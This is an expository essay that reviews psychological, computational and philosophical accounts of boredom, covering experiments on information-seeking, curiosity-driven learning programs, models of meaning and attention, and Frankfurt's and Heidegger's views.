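Here B is the benefit, V is the value of acting straight away, and τ is the time a step of thought takes compared with a step of action. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. When the result is above zero, the agent should stop and think. Agrawal and colleagues propose that people feel this as fatigue.

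For example, if γ is 0.9, V is 100 and thinking takes as long as acting, a step of thought has to bring a benefit of about 11 to be worthwhile. But rats replay paths about 25 times faster than they run them, which makes τ 0.04. Then a benefit of about 0.4 is enough, so stopping to think can be worthwhile quite often.

In simulations, an agent looked for a reward in a small grid of squares. It did no replay, the simulated equivalent of thinking, on its first attempt because it had not yet learned anything to replay. It then did a lot, and stopped once it had learned the route so well that more replay wasn't worth the delay. An easier grid led to less replay. This would explain why hard tasks are more tiring than easy ones, and why rest helps.

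But it also implies that a task should stop being tiring once a person has nothing left to work out. Agrawal and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did easy or hard memory and switching tasks for six hours. Those with the hard tasks increasingly chose smaller, earlier payments, which Agrawal and colleagues read as a sign of fatigue. Yet performance stayed steady throughout. If they were no longer improving, it is hard to see what they would have gained from further thinking.

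The boredom half of the model adds a bonus to the ordinary value of an action:

total value = expected reward + value of information

The value of information is the extra reward an agent can expect later because of what it learns now. Like the value of thinking, it is a gain multiplied by a need. On this account, an agent is bored when the total value of what it is doing is lower than what it could get from doing something else.

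Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two levers. One always gives 1 point. The other's reward starts at 0 and is equally likely to rise or fall by 1 point each turn, whether or not the agent pulls the lever. On average the reward stays at 0, so this lever always looks like the worse choice. But the longer the agent ignores it, the further its reward may have moved from 0.

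After two turns, the second lever has a 1 in 4 chance of being at 2. Pulling it once loses the agent 1 point on average, because the agent gives up a sure point for an expected 0. If the lever is at 2, the agent can stay with it and expect an extra point on every later turn. Otherwise, it can go back to the first lever. With ten turns left after the pull, the expected gain is 2.5 points, which is more than the loss. With only three left, it is 0.75 points, which is less. But after four turns without a pull, the second lever has a 5 in 16 chance of being better and may be at 4, so the expected gain is about 1.3 points, more than the loss even with three turns left.

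This reproduces people's growing inclination to try something else as time passes, and their tendency to explore more when they have longer to use what they find. It also explains why tasks can be boring when they are too easy or impossible, since in both cases the person learns nothing that would change what she does next. If the world stopped changing, the bonus would shrink as the agent learned, raising the question of whether an efficient agent would ever stop exploring.

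Under the model, the clerk also has a reason to leave even though her forms keep their value, because she hasn't been to the archive for a while and there might be something better to do there by now. This uncertainty about alternatives may explain why people tire of a job over months, but it seems too slow to explain her boredom after fifteen minutes, when the archive can hardly have changed. She would also be less bored the next morning, even though the archive had more time to change overnight. The model therefore has to explain this short-term boredom by how little she can still learn from the forms.

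Agrawal and colleagues present simulations and a review of earlier findings, but no new experiment on people. They mention a contrary result from Milyavskaya and colleagues (2019), who found that a boring task raised reported fatigue more than an effortful one did. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the rating scale may have been poor, or that bored people's minds wandered, which tired them. Either is possible, but a theory that mainly aims to separate boredom from fatigue needs a measure that distinguishes them. Agrawal and colleagues suggest measuring pupil size or how much people explore on a later task.

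They also accept that a brain could not do these calculations exactly. Working out which step is most worth replaying would take more effort than the replay saves, and in most tasks nobody can calculate the value of information precisely. Brains would have to use shortcuts, and boredom could be one of them. If so, we should expect it to be wrong fairly often.

### Experiments on information and boredom

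Much of the evidence that Agrawal and colleagues use for their account of boredom comes from three experiments at Princeton. In *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* (2016), Geana, Wilson and colleagues varied how much people could learn from a task and asked them how bored they were.

In the first experiment, 25 students played 24 short games in which they predicted the next number from a machine and earned more points for closer predictions. In the "certain" games, they saw the number before they answered, so they had nothing to learn. In the "random" games, every number from 0 to 100 was equally likely, so they could learn nothing useful. In the "Gaussian" games, the numbers clustered around an average that they could discover by playing.

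In *Information Sampling, Learning and Exploration*, a doctoral thesis that describes the same experiments, Geana (2015) reports average boredom ratings of 80 for the certain games, 63 for the random games and 41 for the Gaussian games. Geana and colleagues chose which game each person played at each point, so the games themselves probably caused the difference between the certain and Gaussian ratings. The result for the random games is less clear, because Geana reports that their place between the other two was not statistically significant. Their ratings started near those of the Gaussian games and ended near those of the certain games, which makes sense if people took a few turns to realise that there was no pattern.

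The games differed in difficulty as well as information. Copying a number that is already on the screen is too easy and takes no skill. To connect boredom with learning more directly, Geana and colleagues measured how much people's errors changed during each game. Boredom was lower where errors changed more, but this is only a correlation. Its size is also uncertain, since it accounts for 26 percent of the variation in the 2016 paper and 58 percent in the thesis.

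People's boredom ratings late in the Gaussian games fit the theory badly. By the second half of a game, most people had a good idea of the average and had almost stopped adjusting their guesses. They had little left to learn, but they were still less bored than in the certain games, where there was also little to learn. Geana suggests that this is because people moved the rating slider in small steps from where they had left it. They may also have enjoyed guessing a number they couldn't see, which would mean that boredom depends on more than information.

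In the second experiment, 20 students could press a button to leave a game and get a new one at random. They could earn up to $7 for points on top of a $12 fee. To earn the most, a student should have stayed to the end of every "certain" game, which offered full points on each turn, and kept leaving other games until a certain one came up. Nobody did this. Students stayed longest in the Gaussian games and left the certain games about as soon as the random ones.

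The students gave up pay to leave a game whose outcomes were certain. Charnov's theorem applied to points can't explain this, because such a game never runs down. They gave up only about $1 to $2, according to Geana, who adds that in pilot work people who were offered as much as $40 for a monotonous task still quit too early. This is good evidence that people will give up money to leave an uninformative task. It is weaker evidence about boredom, because nobody rated their boredom in this experiment. Geana and colleagues infer it from the ratings that other people gave in the first one. The paper's numbers are also slightly inconsistent, since it reports 20 participants but its tests imply 24.

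The third experiment tested opportunity cost. Forty students spent 20 minutes choosing between two virtual slot machines, one of which they had seen pay out three times and the other only once. They knew from the start whether they would then watch an entertaining video, count the words in an article on mathematical typography, play a colour-matching game, or continue with the slot machines, depending on their group. Those expecting the video rated the slot machines as more boring than did those expecting to count words.

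This result supports Kurzban and colleagues' account quite directly, because the task was identical and only the alternative differed. The result is also odd, because the students could not get to the video any sooner by giving up on the slot machines. If boredom depends on the value of alternatives, it seems to depend even on some that aren't available yet. A clerk with a concert that evening might find her forms duller all day, even though leaving work at noon would not make the concert start sooner.

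The students who were more bored also chose the less familiar machine more often. This result links boredom with exploration most closely, but Geana and colleagues did not manipulate the two separately, so something else could have driven both. For example, a bored student might choose carelessly and pick the unfamiliar machine more often by accident. Two findings count against this explanation. The more bored students did choose more randomly, but they also had a stronger preference for the less familiar machine that this randomness did not explain. The link also appeared only in games with six free choices, where students could use what they learned, and not in games with one. However, the groups were small, and the link may not differ between the two kinds of game just because it was significant in only one.

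Geana also built a model that applies Charnov's reasoning to information instead of reward. Her example is a new employee whose company moves her between teams. The longer she stays in one team, the better she gets at its work, so her output rises, unlike the bird's supply of berries. But each new team also teaches her about the company as a whole, which gives her a better start in every later team. So she can do better overall by leaving a team just as she is getting good at its work, especially early on, when she knows little about the company.

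In simulations, an agent that followed this rule learned the features common to all its tasks faster than one that stayed until each task ended. It also noticed changes in its surroundings sooner and, under some settings, earned more. This corrects the berry picture by showing how boredom could be useful even while a person's performance is improving. But the advantage depends on the tasks having something in common. The model also predicts that people will stay longer in each task as they learn more, whereas in the second experiment they left sooner as the session went on. Geana notes that this experiment did not meet the model's assumptions, and reports that people's behaviour broadly matched the model's predictions in a further experiment that did.

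### Choosing the less predictable pictures

*Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task* reports that people came to avoid the more monotonous of two options. It uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a sequence is, to measure monotony. If a button always brings up the same picture, the entropy is zero. If it brings up one of 8 pictures with equal chances, the entropy is 3 bits, and with 64 pictures it is 6 bits.

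In the version with the greatest contrast, one button always showed the same picture and the other showed pictures from a set of 449. Neither button earned a reward. Two laboratory groups of 49 and 53 people and an online group of 40 took part. Within a few dozen turns, participants were choosing the varied button about 80 percent of the time. The researchers controlled what each button did, so the difference in monotony caused this preference.

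The role of boredom is less certain. In the second laboratory group, people who reported more boredom avoided the monotonous button more, with a correlation of 0.32. The researchers had already found a similar correlation in the first group, which makes a chance result less likely, but boredom still accounted for only about a tenth of the variation. To separate boredom from curiosity, the researchers asked people how pleasant and how arousing the task was. People described it much as they described being bored, and quite unlike being curious. These ratings cover the session as a whole, however, and a bored person could still have pressed the varied button because she was curious about the next picture.

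Another 148 people tried 13 pairs of picture sets. They preferred 8 pictures to a single picture more strongly than they preferred 64 pictures to 8, although the larger set was eight times the size of the smaller one in both cases. This is because people judged the sets by the pictures they had seen. After a few turns, they may not have seen any repeats from either the 64-picture set or the 8-picture set, so the two seemed equally varied. They could tell much sooner when a button always showed the same picture. When the researchers calculated entropy from the pictures each person had seen so far, the difference between the two comparisons largely disappeared.

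A model that used this experienced entropy and each person's habit of favouring one side correctly predicted up to 77 percent of choices. That is good for such a simple model, though random guessing would get 50 percent right. Entropy contributed more to the predictions than habit did.

People became more bored even when they chose variety. Among 201 people who rated their boredom before and after the task, the average rose from 35 percent to 91 percent, and it increased whichever button they preferred. This may be because the pictures were unpredictable but people learned nothing from them. A random sequence has high entropy, so it counts as full of information even if nobody can use it. Geana and colleagues, by contrast, looked for a link between boredom and what people could learn. The picture experiment can't distinguish between the two ideas, because no button had a pattern to discover.

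### Artificial boredom

Computer scientists encountered the same difference when they tried to build programs that explore on their own. A program that only collects known rewards may never find better ones, so programmers can add a reward for curiosity. The obvious way is to reward the program for surprise, measured as the error in its predictions. The program then explores what it can't yet predict, which seems like a good way to learn.

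A program rewarded for its prediction errors gets stuck if it finds something it can never predict. Suppose it can watch any of the three number games from Geana's experiment. In the certain game, its error is zero. In the Gaussian game, its error might start at 25 and fall to 5 as it learns the average. In the random game, the best it can do is guess 50 every time, which leaves it wrong by 25 on average, however long it watches. The random game therefore gives the most reward, and the program will keep watching random numbers. Researchers often call this the noisy-TV problem, after a screen full of static.

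Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, addressed the problem in the early 1990s, in work that includes *Curious model-building control systems* (1991). He proposed rewarding a program for improvement in its predictions instead of for error. In the example, the program now gets no reward from the certain game, because there is no error to reduce, or from the random game, because the error doesn't go down. It gets a total reward of 20 from the Gaussian game. The reward then stops, and the program looks for something else it can learn. Geana and colleagues took their measure of learning from this work, so their first experiment partly tests whether Schmidhuber's rule describes people.

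The rule is hard to apply because a program can't tell in advance whether it will improve. Something that takes a long time to learn may look like noise at first, and a program that stops too early will never learn it. A few lucky guesses about noise can also look like progress. The students in the random games had a similar problem, which may be why their boredom rose only after they had played for a while.

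In *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, Yu, Chang and Kanai (2018) designed a learner with an explicit form of boredom. They compare it to a game between a thrower and a catcher, in which the catcher tries to predict where the next ball will go. As the catcher gets used to a throw, that throw loses its value, and the thrower has to find a new one to keep the game interesting.

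In the program, the thrower is a model that predicts what will happen after a particular action, together with a rule for choosing actions. The catcher is a second model that predicts what will happen without knowing which action the thrower chose. Yu and colleagues measure the gap between the two predictions. The reward is the amount by which the gap shrinks when the catcher learns:

reward = gap before learning − gap after learning

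The reward is the drop in the gap, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 gives a reward of 0.3, while a gap that stays at 0.1 gives none, however often the program repeats the action. Yu and colleagues identify boredom with this loss of value through learning. Without boredom, they argue, a curious program would keep treating the same outcomes as new and get stuck on a few of them. They report that their agents with boredom consistently built better models of their surroundings than other curious or exploring agents.

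The program does some of what the functional theory expects of boredom, since it stops valuing what it has already learned and looks for something else, though nothing in the equations requires it to find repetition unpleasant. In principle, it could also stop valuing noise, because noise that doesn't depend on the program's actions leaves no lasting gap between the two predictions. But Yu and colleagues built it for a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so it never had to distinguish random noise from something it hadn't learned yet.

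## How boredom is tied to attention, challenge and meaning

Yu and colleagues' program is rewarded for learning regardless of the subject, but people find some subjects more worth learning about than others. The clerk could spend an afternoon memorising the serial numbers on her forms, get steadily better at it, and still be bored, because she has no use for serial numbers. Many psychologists therefore think that boredom depends on meaning as well as on attention. If so, boredom might push her away from the forms and also direct her towards something she considers worth doing.

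### Two separate causes

In *Boring thoughts and bored minds* (2018), Erin Westgate and Timothy Wilson propose that people become bored when an activity demands more or fewer mental resources than they have available, or when it doesn't serve any goal they value. In their Meaning and Attentional Components model, either condition is enough to cause boredom, and both together cause more of it.

People can pay attention easily when a task's demands match their mental resources, even if both are low. A tired clerk on the train home enjoys a simple matching game on her phone because it needs only the little attention she has left. The same game might bore her after her morning coffee because it would leave most of her attention free. A dense court ruling might bore her on the train because she is too tired to follow it.

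In this model, an activity is meaningful if it serves a goal that matters to the person at the time. The game does, because the clerk wants to unwind. An easy, trivial activity therefore need not be boring, and an important one can be. A father reading his daughter the same picture book for the thirtieth time may think that nothing else he does that day matters as much, but he knows every word and his mind wanders.

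The model predicts a different result for each combination:

| Demands and mental resources | The activity serves a current goal | The activity serves no current goal |
|---|---|---|
| Demands too low | Boredom; make the activity harder | Boredom; look for something interesting |
| Matched, both low | Enjoyment | Boredom; look for something enjoyable |
| Matched, both high | Interest | Boredom; look for something interesting |
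| Demands too high | Boredom; find more mental resources | Boredom; look for something enjoyable |

Across 14 studies, Westgate and Wilson had 1,364 people rate how bored they were, how hard it was to concentrate, and how meaningful an activity felt. The activities ranged from simulated air traffic control to sitting and thinking for pleasure. People were more bored when they had trouble concentrating or found the activity less meaningful. The two effects added together, and neither depended on the other. But people rated all three themselves, and being bored may have led them to judge the activity less meaningful.

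Westgate and Wilson therefore also changed meaning and attention directly. People found the same dull task less meaningful and more boring when it had no donation to charity attached. To disrupt attention, they used the air traffic control task, which bored people when it was too easy or too hard, but frustrated them more as it got harder. They explain that people are bored when they can't keep their attention on a task, and frustrated when this stops them from getting the result they want.

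Lack of meaning might cause boredom only by weakening attention. A clerk who sees no point in her forms may stop trying to concentrate, and then become bored because her mind has wandered. If lack of meaning causes boredom only in this way, she could never be bored while fully absorbed in something pointless, but Westgate and Wilson think she could. To test this, researchers could give people a task that holds their full attention and tell half of them beforehand that nobody will use their answers.

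Under the model, the right response to boredom depends on its cause. The father could give each character a different voice, which makes the reading harder. The clerk might think about the families who can't get paid until she checks their forms. Changing activities can solve either problem only if the new activity is a good choice.

Westgate and Wilson also distinguish interest from enjoyment. Interest takes effort and usually comes from something new or complex, while enjoyment comes from something simple and familiar. They expect under-challenged people to look for interest and over-challenged people to look for enjoyment. Westgate's doctoral thesis, *Why Boredom is Interesting* (2018), reports an experiment in which different types of boredom did lead to different preferences between interest and enjoyment. The distinction may help explain why people in a bare room gave themselves electric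 shocks, since a shock can be interesting without being enjoyable.

Under the model, a bored person only sometimes needs a more meaningful goal. The father, for example, already has one but lacks something to occupy his mind.

### What bored people look for

van Tilburg and Igou, in *Can Boredom Help?*, make a stronger claim. They had already found, in *On boredom*, that bored people tend to think their situation and actions are meaningless. They now argue that this sets off a search for meaning, so bored people should be keener to help others, provided the help seems likely to do some good.

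In a pilot study, van Tilburg and Igou showed 41 people ten minutes of either an instructional video on fish farming or a BBC documentary about ocean life. On a 7-point scale, those who watched the fish farming video were more bored (4.6 against 3.1) and wanted more strongly to do something more meaningful (5.9 against 4.4). Which video they saw accounted for 17 percent of the variation in this wish. But the researchers did not ask whether people also wanted something more fun, and the fish farming group might have said yes to almost any improvement.

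In the first main experiment, 31 students either made 200 guesses about the odds of drawing a red or blue ball or skipped this task. They then read about a project to support education in Zambia and wrote down how much they would give in a single donation. The bored students named an average of €12.94 and the others €5.73, and the group they were in accounted for 21 percent of the variation in the amounts. This difference is big, but the comparison group did no task, so the groups also differed in how long they had been working and perhaps in how tired they were.

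The second experiment fixed part of this problem. Eighty-eight students estimated the number of squares on a screen, either 50 or 100 times. They then read that an independent monitor had judged the charity either effective or largely wasteful. These are the average amounts they said they would give:

| | Effective charity | Ineffective charity |
|---|---|---|
| More bored | €13.52 | €7.88 |
| Less bored | €3.83 | €4.94 |

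Boredom raised the intended donation by almost €10 when the charity was effective and by about €3 when it wasn't. This supports the idea that bored people want to do something useful, because a general wish for stimulation would not explain why the monitor's assessment of the charity mattered. But the evidence that the two increases differed is borderline (p = 0.05), and the difference accounted for only 5 percent of the variation. Strangely, the less bored students offered no more to the effective charity than to the ineffective one.

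Van Tilburg and Igou pooled the two experiments because both were small. They report a *d* (the difference between the groups divided by the usual spread within them) of 0.92, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.35 to 1.55. That is a large effect, but the estimate leaves out the bored students who read about the ineffective charity. For the second experiment, they also seem to have used the wrong comparison, between students who differed both in boredom and in which charity they read about. The donations were also hypothetical, and people may be more generous when they don't have to give the money.

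van Tilburg, Igou and Sedikides, in *In Search of Meaningfulness*, looked at nostalgia, which earlier research had linked to a stronger sense that life is meaningful. In the first of six studies, 102 students copied out either ten or two references about concrete mixtures. Half then recalled any past event, and half a nostalgic one. When students could choose any event, the more bored ones felt more nostalgic (3.96 against 3.02 on a 6-point scale, *d* = 0.52). Boredom made no clear difference when everyone had to recall something nostalgic.

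Two further studies, of 42 and 38 people, found the same effect with a different dull task, tracing spirals. Boredom accounted for 12 and 20 percent of the variation in nostalgia. In the first, the more bored people were no sadder than the others, so they were probably not just trying to cheer themselves up. The average and spread given for the less bored group look like a copying error, since they are identical to those in the reference-copying study and don't fit the reported test.

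The other studies examined the role of meaning. Among 72 students, those who copied more references had a stronger wish to do something meaningful and recalled events with more of the typical features of nostalgia. Statistically, this wish accounted for the link between copying more references and nostalgia. However, answers to the five questions about these features were not very consistent with each other, and van Tilburg and colleagues did not manipulate the wish for meaning separately. In a survey of 90 people, the correlation between frequent boredom and frequent nostalgia was only 0.23. The last study, with 82 students, linked boredom to nostalgia, nostalgia to a sense of meaning in the memory, and meaning in the memory to a sense of meaning in life.

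In all the experiments, van Tilburg and colleagues asked people to recall something. They found that bored people pick more nostalgic memories when they have a reason to think about the past, but not that bored people turn to the past unprompted. Nostalgia is also an odd result if boredom is supposed to redirect people's efforts, because a bored clerk may remember her sister's wedding, feel that her life has meaning, and go back to the same forms.

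Van Tilburg and Igou accept that bored people often want stimulation too, but they ask why someone looking only for stimulation would gamble or pick a fight when jumping in circles would be much easier. They suggest that gambling and fighting can also seem meaningful, for example when a gambler takes pride in his skill or luck, or when a fight is against a rival group. Their earlier work found that boredom led people to value their own group more and look down on other groups.

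This makes the theory more plausible but also harder to test. If giving to a school and insulting a foreigner both count as searches for meaning, hardly anything a bored person does would count as evidence against it. Van Tilburg and Igou mention an experiment that would help, in which bored people choose between something meaningful but unstimulating and something stimulating but meaningless. Until someone runs it, the evidence suggests that boredom makes some meaningful activities more attractive, at least for a few minutes and in people's stated intentions. It doesn't show that boredom steers people towards meaning more strongly than towards other things that relieve it.

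### Harms linked to boredom proneness

*Boredom is the root of all evil—or is it?* (Bieleke, Ripper and colleagues, 2022), however, reviews studies that link boredom proneness, the tendency to be bored often, to smoking, drug use, heavy drinking, emotional eating, aggression, unsafe driving and gambling. Boredom-prone people also tend to exercise less, and were less likely to follow social distancing rules during the COVID-19 pandemic. *The development of the Metacognitions About Boredom Scale (MABS)* (Akbari, Forootan and colleagues, 2026) adds that pathological gamblers score higher on boredom proneness than non-gamblers, and that people in treatment for addiction describe boredom as a major trigger for relapse.

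Most of this research can't show that boredom causes the harm. Elpidorou (2017), in *The Good of Boredom*, points out that the Boredom Proneness Scale measures the trait, not episodes of boredom. A gambler may score high because he gets bored and gambles, because gambling has made everything else seem dull, or because he has poor self-control in general. The last explanation is a serious possibility because low self-control is linked to most of the same harms. Bieleke and colleagues cite correlations between boredom proneness and self-control of −0.61 to −0.74, so the two share roughly 35 to 55 percent of their variation.

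Bieleke and colleagues tried to separate the tendency to be bored from what people do about it. They surveyed 636 people online, using a standard questionnaire on boredom proneness and two new ones. One of the new questionnaires measured the urge to avoid or escape boredom, with statements such as "I'll do anything to stop feeling bored". The other asked how people respond to boredom, for example by doing something useful or something they might regret. Boredom-prone people reported more bad responses and fewer good ones, but boredom proneness was only weakly related to the urge to escape. People with a strong urge to escape reported more responses of both kinds.

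The functional theory would predict this if boredom creates pressure to change without determining how. The result also suggests that boredom-prone people may have less trouble feeling that pressure than finding a good way to act on it. But participants answered the questions only once, about their own habits. Someone who is generally active may report trying hard to escape boredom, getting useful things done and sometimes doing silly things, even if boredom caused none of this.

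Experiments that induce boredom give better evidence of cause, and they show fewer harms. These include the shocks and chocolate described earlier, and van Tilburg and Igou's work links boredom to hostility towards other groups. Akbari and colleagues also mention experimental evidence that boredom can contribute to people taking nicotine or alcohol. But the four studies of economic risk found no sign that bored people gambled more. No experiment has made people boredom-prone over a long period to see whether they take up betting, so the evidence of cause is weakest for the most serious harms.

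### When switching makes boredom worse

Akbari and colleagues suggest that boredom and heavy social media use may reinforce each other. Bored people open an app because it is easy and quickly rewarding. Over time, heavy use may weaken their concentration and make other rewards less enjoyable, so that they get bored more easily.

Katy Tam and Michael Inzlicht tested a short-term version of this loop in seven experiments with 1,223 people, published in 2024. Bored people switched more between videos, and people expected switching to relieve boredom. But students who could switch freely between videos were more bored than when they had to watch just one, and they were less satisfied and found the experience less meaningful. Skipping forwards and backwards within a video had the same effect, and so did switching among videos that students had chosen on YouTube. The results were less clear when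 the experiments used online articles or recruited people from outside universities.

In this case, people followed the urge to leave and ended up more bored. One explanation, based on Westgate and Wilson's model, is that a viewer who leaves after thirty seconds never gets far enough into a video to become absorbed in it or care how it ends. Opportunity cost could also contribute, since being able to switch keeps reminding viewers of what else they could be watching.

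These experiments cast doubt on the idea that boredom reliably leads to better engagement. The thermostat comparison assumes that acting on boredom usually reduces the gap between actual and desired engagement. If switching widens the gap, boredom grows and the person keeps searching without finding anything engaging. The marginal value theorem similarly assumes that a bird can start eating as soon as it reaches the next bush. If videos take several minutes to get good, someone who leaves each one at the first sign of boredom sits through one slow opening after another.

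### Whether the signal or the response is at fault

Functional theorists can reply that boredom may be an accurate signal even when people respond to it badly. A toothache still signals a problem with the tooth if someone treats it with whisky. Likewise, the bored viewer may be right that her video isn't worth watching but wrong to think that the next one will be better. Akbari and colleagues similarly argue that harm depends on how people interpret and manage boredom.

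One questionnaire measures people's beliefs about boredom, for example that it is useful or that it is uncontrollable and harmful. In a sample of 1,021 Iranian adults, these beliefs helped predict problematic social media use even after accounting for more general beliefs about one's own thoughts. But the beliefs could be a result of the problem, since people who can't stop scrolling may come to believe that boredom is uncontrollable.

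The reply is reasonable, but like Bench's point that boredom helps only in some circumstances, it could explain away any bad outcome. To avoid this, researchers need to measure the signal's accuracy separately from how people respond to it. They could message people at random moments to ask what they are doing and how bored they are, then later measure how much each activity benefited them without relying on their memory, for example by how much they learned. If people were as bored during activities that helped them as during those that didn't, boredom would be a poor signal no matter how well they responded to it.

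Researchers could also test the push itself by offering people a good alternative and a bad one that are equally easy to start, making half of the people bored, and checking that everyone understands which is which. If boredom consistently drew people towards the bad one, including those with plenty of self-control, it would be hard to blame only how people respond to boredom. This would count against the claim that boredom improves people's choices, although boredom might still be an accurate sign that their last activity was a waste of time.

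The video experiments come closest to such a test, but they are inconclusive because the only alternatives were more videos, and the researchers didn't check whether the videos people left were worth finishing. A better version would let some people switch to something they had earlier said they cared about. If this relieved their boredom and switching videos didn't, the problem would mostly be what people switched to.

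### Boredom and a life without ends

The experiments deal with goals that last a few minutes, while philosophers have been more interested in what boredom means for a whole life. In "On the Usefulness of Final Ends" (1992), Harry Frankfurt argues that final ends, the things a person wants for their own sake, are themselves useful, because without them she would have nothing worth doing. This differs from the usual view that means are useful and ends are what make them so.

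Suppose the clerk decides to write a history of her town. She now has a reason to visit the archive, learn to read old handwriting and interview her neighbours. These activities have instrumental value as means to the book. But she also needs purposeful activity for its own sake, so they have terminal value too, and the book is partly a means of making them possible. By this reasoning, a wonderful goal that she could achieve by pressing a button would do less to fill her life than a smaller one that took years of varied work.

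Frankfurt thinks a life without any final ends would be boring, and he regards boredom as much worse than a discomfort. When people are bored, their attention becomes less sharp, they respond less to their surroundings, and they stop noticing differences. If this continued, everything in their experience would become alike, until there was no conscious experience left. He points out that bored people tend to fall asleep. Avoiding boredom is therefore a kind of self-preservation that keeps a person's active self going, rather than her body. Bernard Williams also connected boredom with a person's character, in an argument about immortality.

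Frankfurt describes one side of boredom well, but bored people are often restless, as readers of the soil passage were. The clerk who has read the same line three times may be less interested in the differences between forms, but she is painfully aware of the clock and her chair rather than starting to lose consciousness.

Having no final ends also does not necessarily make a person bored. Someone who wanted nothing for its own sake might not even wish to be engaged, and she would then be apathetic instead. Frankfurt's argument works better for someone who still wants to be absorbed in something but has found nothing to care about. Her boredom would be a sign that she still has an active self but nothing to engage it.

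A person might also get by on passing interests, enjoying a game on Monday, a film on Tuesday and a walk on Wednesday without any goal that lasts longer than a day. Westgate and Wilson's model implies that she needn't be bored, because each activity serves a goal she has at the time. Frankfurt would probably answer that her life lacks the connected activity that lasting goals make possible. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow that she would find her life boring, and we can't learn whether she would from experiments on ten-minute tasks.

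In lectures he gave in 1929 and 1930, Martin Heidegger distinguished three forms of boredom, each deeper than the last. The shallowest is boredom with something in particular, such as a long wait at a small railway station. The traveller wants the train, and nothing else at the station interests her. Westgate and Wilson's model easily accounts for this form.

His example of the next form is a dinner party where the food is good, the conversation is lively, and the guest has a pleasant time. When she gets home, she realises that she was bored all evening. She can't say what bored her, because nothing was wrong with the party. She had let the time pass without doing anything that mattered to her. This case is difficult for the functional theory, because boredom that she notices only afterwards can't have prompted her to leave, although it might make her turn down the next invitation. It is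 also possible that she wasn't bored at the party and is now judging the evening by a different standard.

In the deepest form of boredom Heidegger describes, a person becomes indifferent to everything, including her own plans and roles. His example is walking through the streets of a large city on a Sunday afternoon. A livelier street would not help, because the street isn't what causes the boredom. He thinks this indifference can make her aware of possibilities in her life that she has not taken up, and that it is up to her to choose among them. If so, the deepest boredom would lead her to ask which goals to have, but it would not point her to any particular ones.

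This sounds like what Westgate and Wilson call the absence of valued goals. But Heidegger describes and interprets an experience without giving evidence that people who have it go on to choose better lives. Someone who is indifferent to everything may be depressed, and could just as easily conclude that nothing is worth choosing.

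## What a mind that cannot be bored would fail to notice

Boredom often guides people badly, but a person who could never feel it might still be worse off, and how much worse depends on why she couldn't. To be bored by her forms, the clerk has to want to be engaged, sense that the forms don't engage her, remember enough of the morning to find the next form repetitive, and feel bad about it. If any one of these is missing, she won't be bored, but what she loses depends on which one it is.

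### Five ways to lack boredom

The classification below is based on which part of the process is missing. It does not come from the literature on boredom, and a real mind could fit several rows.

| Why the clerk is never bored | What she would tolerate | What she would pursue | What she would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| She judges the forms worthless but feels no discomfort | Worthless work, until she acts on her judgement | Whatever she decides is better, perhaps late | Little, except the push to leave |
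| She no longer tracks whether her work is worth doing | Work that has stopped serving her own goals | Whatever she has already started | The point at which it stopped being worthwhile |
| She no longer wants to be engaged | Any work, or none at all | Almost nothing unprompted | Chances to do things she once enjoyed |
| She finds everything absorbing | Any work, gladly | Whatever is in front of her | That something else matters more |
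| She forgets each form once she has finished it | Endless repetition, if each round is bearable | The same things again, as if they were new | How long she has been doing them |

A clerk who judges without discomfort can still conclude that the last forty forms were a waste of her time. She might then leave, or she might reach for the next form. Regulatory Mode Theory, a theory of self-regulation that Elpidorou uses, treats *assessment* and *locomotion* as largely independent. Assessment is comparing goals and means to see which are most worth pursuing, and locomotion is getting moving and staying in motion. Elpidorou connects boredom with locomotion. If he is right, this clerk could be excellent at assessment and still slow to move.

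A clerk who no longer notices whether an activity is worthwhile still cares how she spends her time. Suppose she takes up handwriting drills so that she can read old documents for her town history. Within a month she has learned all she can from them, but she keeps doing them every evening for a year. She would be dismayed if somebody pointed this out.

The clerk who no longer wants to be engaged is the apathetic colleague from earlier, and her lack of boredom is only part of what she has lost. Elpidorou describes a brain-scanning study in which Danckert and Merrifield compared people who were resting, bored, or doing a task that needed sustained attention. Parts of the same brain network were active in all three conditions, but activity in the anterior insula moved in the opposite direction to the network's only during boredom. Danckert and Merrifield suggest that this reflects a failed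 attempt to engage. Their idea fits the distinction between boredom and apathy, but activity in one region is weak evidence of what a person was trying to do, and they did not scan apathetic people.

A clerk who finds everything absorbing has a less obvious problem, since she probably notices more about the forms than anyone else in the office. But if the archive, the forms and a dripping tap all absorb her equally, her interest doesn't help her choose between them, and she has to rely on plans or on other people. Someone with wide interests is different because they still like some things more than others.

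The forgetful clerk is still capable of boredom, but it never builds up because she loses the memories that would make the next form seem repetitive. Resetting an emulation to an earlier saved state would have the same effect. The clerk also loses whatever she learned, so she can't get better at the work or find out that she dislikes it.

### The comparison with pain

In "The Good of Boredom", Elpidorou compares a mind without boredom to a body without pain. People born unable to feel pain have difficult and often short lives, because they don't sense harm in time to protect themselves and so injure themselves often and badly. Pain is unpleasant, but the capacity for it is useful because it signals harm and gets people to change what they are doing. Elpidorou thinks boredom similarly protects people from situations that don't fit their interests and desires. Without boredom, he argues, we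 would not notice that a situation was unsatisfying and would do nothing to get out of it.

He limits this to occasional boredom in healthy people. Someone can value the capacity to be bored and still want to be bored as little as possible, which is how most people feel about pain.

The comparison shows that an unpleasant state can be worth having. Whether boredom is such a state depends on what it detects. A doctor can see a burn on a patient's hand even if the patient neither feels it nor cares about it. According to Elpidorou, boredom detects a mismatch between what a person desires and what her situation offers. That mismatch depends partly on her desires, so it disappears if, for example, a clerk stops wanting more than her forms can give her.

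Elpidorou's argument therefore works better for the clerk with the handwriting drills, who still has desires but is failing to fulfil them, than for the apathetic clerk or the absorbed one. Those two are missing something only if a life can go badly for someone who wants nothing else from it, and philosophers disagree about whether it can.

Even when desires are intact, it isn't obvious what boredom detects. Elpidorou calls some boredom appropriate, such as boredom in a supermarket queue, because the situation offers nothing engaging. He also discusses students who are bored in a class that matters to them. Their boredom fits the situation in one sense, because the class has failed to engage them, but not in another, because it stops them from concentrating on material they need.

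The student's case makes the comparison with pain awkward. If boredom signals only that she is not engaged, it is nearly always accurate, but it doesn't help her decide whether to leave. It would be much more useful if it signaled that the class isn't worth her attention, but in this case that signal would be wrong.

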